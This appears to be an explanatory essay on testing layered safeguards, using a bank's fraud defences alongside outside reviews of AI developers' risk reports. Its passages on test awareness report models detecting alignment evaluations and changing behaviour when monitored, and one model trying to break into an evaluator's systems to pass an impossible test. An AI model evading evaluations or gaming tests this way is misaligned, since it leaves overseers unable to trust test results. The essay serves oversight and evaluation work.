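Before a reviewer can decide whether to believe a bank's claim about how safe its layers are, the claim has to be testable. Suppose the bank says that a large fraud will get past all its layers less than once in 20 years. If thieves make about 50 serious attempts a year, that is fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts, so the layers together must fail less than 0.1% of the time. The estimate of 50 attempts matters as much as the failure rate. If thieves make 500 attempts a year instead, layers that fail 0.1% of the time will let a fraud through about every two years.

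### What a clean run of tests can show

The reviewer can plant realistic frauds and count how many get past every layer. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives, for small p,

highest failure rate consistent with a clean run ≈ 3 / n.

If none of 3,000 planted frauds gets through, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, which is just enough for the bank's claim. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 3,000. If one fraud does get through, the bank needs about 4,750 tests in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. If the bank repairs the flaw instead, it has a new system and has to start the tests again from zero.

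Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. Commercial aircraft, for example, must meet a standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Aircraft engineers get around this by combining tests with what they know about the design. If analysis has made them 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, then n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. They also make the claim in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing might justify the first year of service, and that year's experience helps justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby set out this reasoning. The bank could apply it to a payment cap, but probably not to a model that reads invoices, because nobody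 could justify the initial confidence in the model.

### The common-cause estimate

When testing the whole system often enough is impractical, evaluators can test each layer separately and multiply the miss rates, but this works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the bank relies on an AI fraud monitor, a phone call to the supplier and a clerk, and each misses 5% of frauds. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of frauds, which is one-eighth of the rate the bank can accept.

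Nuclear engineers correct such figures with a "beta factor", β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also defeats its companions. For three layers that each fail with probability Q,

P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³.

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the chance that all three layers fail together is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045³, or about 0.5%. That is 40 times the independent figure and five times what the bank's claim allows. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures, so a fourth layer would lower the total only from 0.509% to 0.500%. To meet its claim, the bank would have to reduce β, the fraction of failures that share a cause, from 10% to about 1.8%, or cut every layer's failure rate from 5% to about 1%.

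The estimate is only as accurate as the value used for β, and the bank has no long record of accidents from which to calculate it. If all three layers were AI models with the error correlation of about 0.39 that researchers have measured, β would be about 0.4 and the joint failure rate about 2%. The formula also assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer, so it overestimates the joint failure rate when some shared causes defeat only two.

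Testing the whole system provides a check on β. In 3,000 planted frauds, independent layers would fail together about 0.4 times on average, while a β of 10% would produce about 15 joint failures. A clean run would therefore be strong evidence against a β that high, but only for causes that were present during the tests. If a server that all the layers use breaks down one day in 1,000, a week of testing will probably miss the breakdown, however many frauds the reviewer plants. The reviewer should switch the server off and watch what happens to the payments. If they all stop, a breakdown is expensive but lets no fraud through.

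### A safety case for the layers together

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general form as a hierarchy in which the main claim is supported by smaller claims, each supported by still smaller claims or by evidence such as tests. They also want critics to challenge the argument. For the bank, the main claim is that at most 0.1% of frauds get past all three layers, and the supporting claims might look like this.

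| Supporting claim | Evidence | When the claim lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer catches at least 95% of frauds | Planted frauds, with the other two layers switched off | Somebody changes the layer's model, instructions or staff |
| The layers work together | 3,000 further planted frauds, with everything switched on | A fraud gets past all three layers |
| The bank knows what the layers share | A list of shared data, suppliers and administrators, with tests in which each one fails | Somebody adds a supplier or an administrator account |
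| Every layer is running | Daily test payments that each layer should block | A layer misses its daily test |

Each layer needs to be tested alone because the others hide its performance. If the first two layers independently catch 95% of frauds each, only seven or eight of 3,000 planted frauds will reach the clerk, too few to measure how well the clerk works. These tests need a copy of the system, since switching off two layers in the real one would invite theft. The layers also need to be tested together, because safeguards that work separately can interfere with one another.

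The last row of the table is easy to neglect. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and the company changed an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse as a result. If one of the bank's three layers were off for eleven months of a year, the average joint failure rate for that year would be about 0.23%, or 18 times the design figure, even with independent layers. The bank's claim would no longer hold, even though nobody made a mistake in the original tests.

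A safety case can be wrong in ways its structure does not reveal, such as omitting a hazard nobody thought of. For the gravest risks, the supporting science may also be missing. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A bank trying to stop fraud is better placed because it can at least define a fraud and count how many get through.

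### Why test scores mislead

A model can have a high average score and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. These models succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem to have had the necessary ability but not used it reliably.

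The stricter measure is more relevant to an overseer, because a thief can submit several versions of the same fraud and needs only one approval. An overseer with these scores would fail on about one kind of fraud in seven, compared with one fraud in 25 to 50 on a single try. The exact figures will not carry over to a bank, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A bank can measure the gap between the two measures for its own overseer by planting each fraud several times with small changes.

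A more serious problem is that models may recognise tests. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test.

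A clean run of tests can be much weaker evidence if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose the bank runs 3,000 tests of whether its payments agent will steal, and the agent suspects a test in 96% of them. If a suspicious agent might be hiding its usual behaviour, only the other 120 tests are good evidence. With no thefts in those 120, the bank can support a theft rate of at most 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% it could support if all 3,000 tests were good evidence.

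An agent that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion, so 2.5% may be too cautious. But 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's research, says that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down, so even the 120 tests may include some that the agent recognised.

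Models can also earn a good score by cheating. UK AISI accidentally set one cyber test that was impossible to solve, and the model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The institute uses a monitor to count cheating and treats the count as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some cases.

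The bank can make its tests more realistic by hiding them among real payments, but this may not always work. It can also test the other layers against an agent that has been told to steal. This second test is useful whether or not the agent would steal by choice, as long as the agent tries as hard as a real thief would.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists several kinds of tests that need further research. These include evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, benchmarks that close the gap between reliability in tests and in real use, and adversarial tests of several agents working together. The consensus doesn't supply these methods, so reviewers have to allow for models recognizing tests, which they can't yet prevent.

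### Reviewing the reviewers

If a developer writes its own safety case, chooses the evidence and can suppress criticism, it has the final say on whether its system is safe. An outside reviewer adds a layer, but that layer may be weak or depend on the developer. Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much the strength and independence of outside review can vary.

An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR warned at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

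METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. A survey of how staff used the model was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's argument was weak.

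METR had much better access when it reviewed the August 2026 report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They could then compare what the company had told the public with what it had written privately.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would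 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Given so wide a range, the public statement may have been true, but it expressed more certainty than the company had.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

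Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the danger it describes. METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that redacted material was not important to its conclusions except where noted.

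One remedy is to let a second outside body read the full version and confirm that nothing redacted would change the conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urges the US Congress to seek the full report and subpoena Anthropic.

A developer's power to veto a review is worse than a power to redact it, because readers may never learn that a review was blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the blocked ones. A contract should at least let the reviewer disclose a veto.

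Independence also requires more than avoiding financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work, apart from free use of the company's models. Even so, the developer's report and the outside review both rely on the developer's records, so a false record could mislead both. METR could partly check for this by using models from all developers, which gave an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. It could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks.

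METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, so outside review of this kind does not act as a barrier. A bank could go further by requiring an outside reviewer's approval before it gives an agent new powers, and by allowing appeals so that the reviewer does not have the final say.

Developers are also starting to hand safety evaluations to AI systems. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight, and call for methods to check it. Until better methods exist, people can redo a random sample of the evaluations by hand, as long as the AI evaluator cannot tell in advance which ones they will check.
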